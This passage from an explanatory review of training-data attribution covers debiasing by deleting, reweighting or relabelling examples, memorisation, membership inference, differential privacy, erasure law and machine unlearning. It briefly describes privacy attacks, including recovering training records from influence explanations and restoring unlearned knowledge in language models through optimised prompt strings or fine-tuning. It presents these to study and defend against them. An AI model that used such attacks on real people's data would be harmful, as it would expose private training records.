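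Average accuracy on data with the original mixture may also fall, because the shortcut helps there. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which improves worst-group accuracy by fine-tuning a small part of an image model, lost 1.8 points of average accuracy on this kind of data. *SegDebias* (2025) compared methods that correct a model at test time, found that all of them slightly lowered average accuracy on CelebA, and attributed the drop to removing the shortcut.

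### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Auto-D3M needs no group labels. It assumes that a neglected group depends on different training examples than other groups do. For each class, it finds the first principal component of the validation examples' attribution vectors, which is the direction in which the vectors vary most. It splits the validation examples by their position along that direction, with the lower-performing group set to 35% of the class, and then runs D3M using the two groups as labels.

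A method without group labels must assume something about which groups matter, because any classifier that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on the group made up of exactly those mistakes. For example, if a classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 faces right, its worst-group accuracy is zero when the other 100 faces are defined as a group. The method will miss any group that doesn't fit its assumption.

Auto-D3M matched D3M on CelebA-Age but did about six points worse on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through the components and chose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without, so the result relied partly on their prior knowledge of the bias.

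They also applied Auto-D3M to ImageNet, which has no labels for its biases. The method separated photographs of tench, a fish, into those with and without a person, and photographs of cauliflower into cooked and uncooked. For red wolves, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3%, and to 52.4% when people labelled the validation groups by hand.

Jain and colleagues say that overall ImageNet accuracy did not change significantly, but overall accuracy is a weak test for harm elsewhere. In the version with hand-labelled red wolves, overall accuracy fell by 0.26 points, or about 130 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, while the model recognised perhaps nine more of the 50 red wolves. The fall may be noise between training runs, though overall accuracy also fell when they corrected each of the other three classes with hand-made labels.

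Self-influence, the score that helps find wrong labels, is another way to look for unlabelled groups. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues use it to look for examples that contradict a spurious correlation, such as an old woman in the age data. They note that the main difficulty is detecting these examples correctly.

### Reweighting with a limit on lost accuracy

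Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, reduce the weights of some examples by different amounts, whereas deletion removes an example entirely. They consider two definitions of fairness for decisions such as who gets a loan. Demographic parity requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose correct label is favourable.

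For each training example, influence functions estimate how deleting it would change the unfairness gap (Fᵢ) and the loss on the validation set (Uᵢ). Let cᵢ be the amount taken off the example's weight, from 0 to 1. The method then solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which everything is a weighted sum:

minimise Σ cᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢFᵢ = −(current gap) and Σ cᵢUᵢ ≤ 0.

In words, it closes the gap with the smallest total cut in the examples' weights that doesn't raise the estimated loss. Suppose the gap is 0.05. Deleting example A would reduce the gap by 0.04 but raise the loss by 0.01, and deleting example B would reduce both by 0.02. The solution is to delete A and halve the weight of B, which closes the gap exactly and leaves the estimated loss unchanged.

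Li and Liu prove that under mild conditions some set of cuts reduces the gap without raising the loss. The proof applies to the estimated changes, which treat the model's response as linear. On Adult, a set of 45,222 census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, their estimates for single records closely matched the results of retraining. For groups of 250 records, the correlation stayed high but the errors were larger. They therefore added two settings that tighten or loosen the constraints and tuned them on the validation set.

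They tested the method on income, reoffending, crime and credit data, with logistic regression and small neural networks. In most comparisons it improved fairness without losing accuracy, and in a few it lost a little. Most rival methods lost some accuracy. Demographic parity is harder to achieve without losing accuracy. If 30% of one group and 10% of another earn over $50,000, even a perfect classifier violates it, and equalising the decisions would require the classifier to make mistakes.

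Later work uses similar tests. *IFFair* (2025) chooses weights that reduce the difference in influence between groups. On seven data sets and two networks, it reports better trade-offs than earlier methods of adjusting the data. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* estimates, without retraining, the parameters that would result from dropping the most unfair examples. *LiLAW* (2025) learns weights based on how difficult each example is. On the Adult data set, it generally improved fairness across sex, race and age, but recall fell slightly for people earning over $50,000.

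The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that reweighting can preserve more accuracy than changing labels or leaving out sensitive information, but can make a classifier unstable and the process less transparent.

### Changing the labels

A wrongly labelled example still contains useful information if someone can correct the label. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) uses influence functions to find examples that raise the validation loss, then changes their labels instead of deleting them. The paper uses "bias" to mean wrong labels or a mismatch between training and test data, and it doesn't measure gaps between groups.

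With two classes, relabelling means flipping the label. If the model gives probability p to the current label, the example's loss changes from −log p to −log(1 − p). This changes the total gradient by −∇L/(1 − p), where L is the old loss, while deleting the example would change it by −∇L. The estimated benefit of relabelling is therefore 1/(1 − p) times that of deletion, which is twice as large when p = 0.5 and ten times as large when p = 0.9.

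Kong and colleagues conclude that relabelling harmful examples always gives a lower test loss than deleting them. This follows from the linear estimate, but a linear estimate is less trustworthy for a change ten times as large. In practice, their method had the lowest test loss, or tied for it, on nearly all of ten data sets with logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the loss of one neural network from 0.77 to 0.61 but raised that of a weaker one from 1.16 to 1.26. It made no difference on Adult, the only one of its data sets also used in the fairness experiments above.

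Relabelling too many examples can also damage clean data. On handwritten digits with no added errors, changing 71 of 11,684 labels lowered the test loss from 0.025 to 0.021, but changing 530 raised it to 0.090.

Luo and colleagues, who cite this relabelling method as earlier work, found similarly that rewriting a language model's training answers worked better than deleting or doubling them. Li and Liu also saw larger changes in loss from flipping labels than from reweighting, but they preferred reweighting, partly because training on altered records about people could be legally questionable. Changing "did not repay the loan" to "repaid" to improve a fairness score corrects an error only if the original record was wrong.

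### How much labelled data the correction needs

All these methods rely on a validation set and can go wrong if it is small. Kong and colleagues tested different validation set sizes on the digits data after corrupting 40% of the training labels. Ordinary training gave a test loss of 0.52.

| Validation examples | Validation loss after relabelling | Test loss after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.343 |
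| 200 | 0.058 | 0.208 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.140 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.085 |

With 100 validation examples, the validation loss is very low but the test loss is five times higher, because the relabelling has partly overfitted to those examples.

The problem is worse for group fairness because it depends on the size of the smallest group. A validation set of 1,000 people may include only 20 from the group the developer is trying to help. The Waterbirds validation set has an unusually large number of examples from the worst group, 133 compared with 56 in the training set. A developer with that much validation data could train on it directly. DFR does this, and it beat D3M on Waterbirds.

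### Choosing the groups

Developers must choose which groups to protect, and they can't protect every group. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, point out that CelebA has 40 yes-or-no attributes. Balancing every combination would require equal numbers of examples in 2⁴⁰ groups, more than a trillion. Correcting for gender alone could leave a classifier performing just as poorly for old women with dark skin. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that methods using group labels assume that the developer already knows the relevant groups.

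In medicine, the group on which a model does worse may have nothing to do with demographics. In 2020, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described X-ray classifiers that detected a collapsed lung less well in patients without a chest drain. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the classifiers did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. A developer who compared only men with women might miss this. In principle, Auto-D3M could separate patients with and without drains, but Jain and colleagues tested it only on public image and text benchmarks.

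Even knowing the groups may not be enough to reduce social bias in language models. *RobustDebias* (2026) reports that training for the worst-performing group reduces this bias only if the method also uses information specific to it. This is plausible because a model can predict text about two groups equally well while reproducing stereotypes about both. A version that defined its subgroups precisely by demographics still missed differences within them.

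### Biases spread through the whole data set

D3M works when some examples do much more harm than others. Suppose instead that a company's 10,000 performance reviews rate every woman half a point too low. Each woman's review contributes equally to the error, so D3M can't single out any of them as more harmful. If the developer deletes a tenth of the women's reviews at random, the ratings in the rest are still half a point too low.

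*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that true labels exist and that this kind of bias comes from a labelling process that distorted them. It reweights the whole data set so that training on it is equivalent to training on the true labels. This doesn't require any individual record to be responsible for the bias, but the correction is only as good as the assumption about how the process distorted the labels.

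Attribution might not detect the problem. If managers also underrated women in the validation examples, a model that does the same will agree with the labels, and its accuracy will look equally high for men and women. The developer would need evidence from outside the reviews, such as sales figures or a second rating by someone who didn't know the employee's gender.

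## Privacy: memorisation, erasure and the effect of one person's data

Someone whose medical record is in a training set has reason to care how much that record changed the model. If the effect is large, an outsider may be able to detect the record, and removing its effect from the model takes substantial work. If the effect is close to zero, the person has less to fear but also a weaker claim to credit or payment.

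### Memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define memorisation as an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example. For an input xᵢ with label yᵢ,

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained with i predicts yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained without i predicts yᵢ],

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is the deletion version of the self-influence that helps find wrong labels. Suppose models label a cat photograph correctly 95% of the time if they trained on it and 90% of the time if they didn't. Its memorisation is 0.05. If the photograph's label wrongly said "dog", the two figures might be 95% and 2%, and its memorisation would be 0.93.

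Measuring this by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they then compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. Every run therefore counts towards every example's estimate, as with datamodels. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

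About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Many were mislabelled or odd, yet removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman's earlier explanation was that real data contain many rare kinds of thing with only one or two examples each, and a model can learn such a kind only by memorising its examples. It can't tell a useful rare example from a mistake, so it memorises both. In support, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images whose accuracy depended substantially on memorised training images, including 1,298 that depended on a single one.

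People with the most unusual records are therefore likely to be the most exposed, and reducing memorisation to protect them would make the model worse at cases like theirs.

Duplicates can hide memorisation, as in the earlier case of example A and its copy A′. If a person's record appears twice, its score could be near zero even though the model has fully memorised it.

### Guessing who was in the training data

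Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker may succeed just by querying the model. They trained a second model to recognise how the target model's predictions differ between inputs it was trained on and other inputs. They tested the attack on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and their data sets included hospital discharge records. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training set was a patient at an addiction clinic.

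The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This guess is often wrong for easy records, which have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. A stronger attack trains many models with and without the record and checks which group the target model resembles. The definition of memorisation uses the same comparison. *WaKA* (2024) notes that examples with high self-influence often carry a greater privacy risk.

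*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) argues that the attack works only if the record's influence is unique to it, however strong that influence is. If two patients have almost the same history, the attacker may be able to tell that somebody with that history was in the data, but not which of them. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models often treated a training record's close neighbours as if those had been in the training data too.

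A person's privacy risk can also change when someone else's data is removed. For example, deleting one of two near-identical records makes the other unique. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described a related pattern, which they called the privacy onion effect, in which removing the most exposed layer of records exposed another layer. Developers who delete the riskiest records therefore need to measure the risk again.

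### Differential privacy

Attribution measures a record's effect after training, whereas differential privacy limits every record's effect in advance. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the procedure is almost as likely to produce a given model with the record as without it. Developers usually achieve this for neural networks by capping the length of each example's gradient at every training step and adding random noise.

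The definition limits memorisation. If δ is zero, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any prediction by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). An attacker who starts with even odds can guess membership correctly at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the time.

| ε | Largest possible memorisation | Best possible membership guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 95.3% |
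| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may do much worse. Still, a large ε guarantees very little by itself.

When ε is small, tracing a prediction to one record is almost pointless, because no single record can have changed the prediction's probability much. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) write in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that attribution is meant to measure the same individual effects that differential privacy suppresses. The rare examples that Feldman and Zhang found useful lose the most influence, since the model can't rely on any one of them alone.

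A group of records can still have an effect, because the guarantee weakens from ε to kε for k records. Someone with ten records in a data set protected at ε = 0.1 therefore has only the protection of ε = 1, shown in the table's second row. A developer who wants to protect people has to treat all of a person's records as one unit.

### What erasure law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. The right has exceptions, for instance for legal claims, and the article doesn't mention trained models.

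The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Authorities judge this case by case. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, the authorities can order the developer to erase part of the data set or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole data set or the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures.

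The European test for anonymity concerns what information someone can get from a model. Most research on unlearning instead requires that the model behave as if it had never seen the data.

### Using attribution to unlearn

Retraining without the data to be forgotten is the surest way to meet the research standard. Approximate unlearning is meant to produce a similar model with less computation. Its formal definition compares the distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained models, using the inequality from differential privacy in both directions. A model trained with differential privacy at a small ε therefore already meets the definition for any single record.

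For other networks, the common approach is to raise the loss on the examples to be forgotten by following the gradient upwards. It is hard to know when to stop. Suppose the owner of the 9 in the pool {1, 2, 9} asks for its removal. The model predicts 4, with a squared error of 25 on the 9, and a retrained model would predict 1.5, with an error of 56.25. Raising the error moves the prediction down to 1.5 and then past it, because nothing in the procedure identifies 56.25 as the right value. With many examples to forget, each reaches its target error at a different time.

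Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem and use data attribution to supply the targets. Their method, Datamodel Matching, has three steps:

1. Take the forgotten examples and a small sample of the retained ones. For each example x, fit a linear datamodel of the model's output, with coefficients βᵢ(x).
2. Predict the output of a model retrained without the forgotten set F, by subtracting the forgotten examples' coefficients from the current output:

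   h(x) = f(x) − Σᵢ∈F βᵢ(x).

3. Fine-tune the existing model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and h(x).

Georgiev and colleagues first tested the last step on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, using the true outputs of retrained models as targets. The fine-tuned models closely matched the retrained ones with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. A new training run stopped early needed more than 60% of that computation to match the retrained models equally well on the forgotten examples. With predicted targets, the method did nearly as well and beat every earlier method they tested. Several of the earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

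If a developer makes a model forget a random set of training examples, subtracting each example's effect on itself (its memorisation score) is enough to predict the new outputs, because two random examples rarely affect each other. For a non-random set, the prediction must also include the effects between examples. One person's photographs, for instance, probably resemble one another, so forgetting them all changes the model's output on each photograph by more than that photograph's memorisation score.

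These savings leave out the computation for the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues fitted them using 1,000 to 40,000 trained models, so the method saves computation only if the same datamodels serve a great many deletion requests. For a single request, retraining takes less. TRAK needs about 1,000 times less computation than datamodels, and the method still beat competing methods when it used TRAK's estimates, though the match was worse. But even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much computation as the original training. Georgiev and colleagues also tested only single requests, on classifiers with few classes. After many requests, the model might change too much for the stored datamodels to fit it.

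### Auditing against retrained models

One kind of audit uses membership inference to test the unlearned model. An attacker sees the model's output on either an example it was meant to forget or one it never trained on, and guesses which kind it was. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be no better than chance. However, a model that answers at random also passes this test, because its output doesn't depend on the example.

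Georgiev and colleagues therefore compare the outputs of unlearned models with those of retrained models. They produce 100 of each, record each model's margin on an example, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of margins, which is zero if they are identical. They repeat this for forgotten, retained and unseen examples, and report the 95th percentile as well as the average because a few badly handled records may barely change the average. By this measure, Datamodel Matching is close to retraining, but not identical. Its largest deviations were on retained examples, possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

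The audit covers only the outputs on the chosen examples. Someone with the model's parameters might still find traces of the forgotten data that the outputs don't show.

### Certified removal for convex models

For models whose loss is convex with a single minimum, such as regularised logistic regression, a developer can prove that removal worked. Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced a method for this, certified removal, in 2019. It takes one Newton step, which resembles an influence estimate but uses the Hessian of the remaining data.

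In the toy pool, the loss gradients for the 1 and the 2 at the current prediction of 4 add up to 10, and the curvatures add up to 4. The Newton step is −10/4 = −2.5, which gives 1.5, the exact retrained answer. Logistic regression's loss isn't quadratic, so the step leaves a small error that could in principle reveal something about the deleted record. Guo and colleagues bound this error and add enough randomness during the original training to mask it. The errors build up over successive removals, and once they exceed what the randomness can mask, the developer has to retrain.

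The proof requires convexity, so it doesn't cover deep networks. According to Georgiev and colleagues, methods that offer guarantees for deep networks tend to reduce accuracy considerably or require big changes to training. For example, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data among several separately trained models and retraining only the model whose data included the deleted record.

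### Whether language models really forget

Information that a language model has been made to forget often comes back. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it. In one study it cites, attackers without access to the model's parameters recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to their prompts.

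Further training can accidentally restore what a model was made to forget. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that fine-tuning on harmless text partly reversed the effects of the methods it tested, more so when that text overlapped with the forgotten material. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method, K-FADE, and two earlier ones on a seven-billion-parameter model that was supposed to forget hazardous biology. After only 200 fine-tuning steps of eight examples each, the model regained nearly all its performance on the test questions. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than the others, but not fine-tuning on related papers. A company that keeps control of its model can reapply K-FADE's update after each round of fine-tuning, but it can't do this once other people have the parameters.

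*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that further training easily reverses most unlearning methods because they change the model's internal activity along the few directions in which it varies most, and these are easy to restore. The paper's method instead changes directions in which the activity varies less, and more of the unlearning remained after further training.

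*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reported further progress with a method called JensUn. After 400 unlearning steps, the model answered only 3% of the forgotten questions, even after more fine-tuning on related questions. A stronger attack raised accuracy on three held-out topics to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The other methods tested in the paper failed in the same comparison.

If an unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten data rises after fine-tuning, some of the information may have remained, or the model may be learning it afresh. *BLADE* (2026) trains its unlearned models on the forgotten data for one more pass, which undoes some of the forgetting for both its own method and the strongest competing one. Some of that loss would occur even with perfect unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the fair comparison, which is to apply the same fine-tuning to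 a model retrained without the forgotten data. If the unlearned model's accuracy goes from 30% to 60% and the retrained model's goes from 30% to 35%, about 25 points of the rise come from information that unlearning failed to remove.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for DareU, an unlearning method that relies on an attribution classifier. Models treated with DareU relearned the forgotten answers more slowly than models treated with several standard methods, but they didn't resist relearning as well as a retrained model. Like O'Brien and colleagues' results on filtering, this suggests that a developer who needs lasting removal should leave the data out of training whenever possible.

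### When removing any one person changes nothing

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford reported in August 2026 that the effect of any one image, person or artist on a picture generated by a diffusion model shrinks as the training set grows. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. To find out what the model would have produced without a particular image, person or artist, they built ensembles of separately trained components and averaged the components' predictions at every step.

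Each item trains a different combination of components. With four components, for example, six images can each train a different pair. To remove the image that trained components 1 and 2, the researchers switch off both. Each of the other five images trained component 3, component 4 or both, because no other image trained the pair 1 and 2. The number of combinations grows very fast as components are added, and 20 components would in principle be enough for 184,756 items.

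They then generated a picture, regenerated it from the same noise with each item removed in turn, and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. They did this for 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, whether measured in pixels (R² = 0.85) or by meaning (R² = 0.59). It fell even though the radius is a maximum over more removals in a larger training set, which by itself would tend to raise it.

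When Dai and Gifford divided handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, the effect of each removal shrank as the total grew from 256 to 8,192 images. The fall therefore wasn't just due to each item being a smaller share of the data. The effect also shrank in models that follow text prompts.

Switching off components also leaves a smaller ensemble and weakens the influence of other images that trained the same components, so the measured change probably overstates the effect of the item itself. The method was checked against 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, trained by leaving out one image at a time from sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and the radius was again smaller with more data. This is good support, but it covers only a fourfold increase in data, whereas the ensembles cover more than a six-hundredfold increase. The result for artists rests on just two ensembles.

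#### Redundancy

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the effect disappears because a large data set repeats the features that matter. A large collection of landscapes may behave like A and A′ without containing exact copies, because the model can learn the same thing about light on water from many artists' work. If so, removing duplicates would make outputs easier to attribute, and the same decline should appear in other kinds of model. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) says that whether it appears in language models is still an open question.

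Redundancy also explains why resemblance is a poor guide to influence. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture that looked most like an eighteenth-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the picture almost unchanged. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing all the work of the painter of the closest match changed the picture a lot.

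As with the two copies, the artists may still have contributed something together, and Dai and Gifford accept that their result doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups. *GUDA*, for instance, estimates the influence of a group of images, such as those in one style, by making the trained model unlearn them.

They also suggest that unattributable outputs could undermine a copyright infringement claim by refuting access to the work. That seems doubtful, because a developer who trained a model on a work had access to it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, concludes more modestly that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

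#### How much privacy this gives

Dai and Gifford describe the decline as a natural privacy property of models trained on enough data. This property is much weaker than differential privacy because it is an average trend and guarantees nothing for any particular person. They note that even generators trained on about a billion images produce near-copies of training images roughly once in a million samples. "Unattributable" also usually means that the change was small, not that there was none, and the threshold for "small" is a matter of judgement. Of 3,731 black-and-white digits, only 14 stayed exactly the same whichever item was removed.

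The third reason is that they measured effects on newly generated pictures. A membership attack instead tests the model on the person's own photograph, where the effect of having trained on it is likely to be largest. An attacker could therefore identify people in the training set even if the faces the model generates don't depend on any one person's data.

### The privacy cost of attribution

Showing a user the training records behind a decision discloses those records. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that display the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. Training records often appeared in the explanations of their own predictions, so an attacker could confirm that a record was in the training data by requesting an explanation of the model's prediction for it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods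 in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the attacker can then be certain the record was used in training, whereas other attacks only allow a guess.

They then tried to recover the whole data set. Random queries kept returning the same few unusual records, which were influential almost everywhere, so they wrote an algorithm that looks for queries where the records already found have little influence. For data with many features, it recovered almost everything. Members of minorities were at especially high risk, because unusual records tend to be more influential.

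Hiding the records and releasing only the scores reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In the pool {1, 2, 9}, the 2 has an influence of −0.67 on the prediction. If the owner of the 1 leaves, the influence of the 2 changes to −1.75, so the owner of the 2 could learn something about the 1 from their own score. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) demonstrated such a membership attack on data-value scores. Self-influence can also identify members, although *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) notes that calculating it requires privileged access to the model and its training data.

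Adding noise to the scores could protect people, but the amount needed depends on the most that one record could change them. For influence functions, the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can greatly amplify a record's gradient in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Fu and colleagues argue that damping and random projection make typical scores smoother but don't guarantee a limit on one record's effect for every data set, so the noise may have to be large enough to scramble the ranking. They think methods that compare each record only with its near neighbours are more promising, because fewer other people affect each score. However, *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (2022) reports that its private values were still useful in experiments.

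The protection needed also depends on who receives the scores. Fu and colleagues distinguish between publishing everybody's scores and telling each owner only their own. When owners see only their own score, it can depend freely on their record, and only other people's records need protection. This would suit someone who asks how their data affected a model, but it wouldn't allow a public ranking.

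Most attribution methods also require the developer to keep the training data. Georgiev and colleagues' unlearning method uses the examples to be forgotten as inputs for fine-tuning. A hospital that deletes its patients' records as soon as training ends has less data for thieves to steal, but it may then lack the data it needs if a patient later asks how their record affected the model or asks for that effect to be removed.
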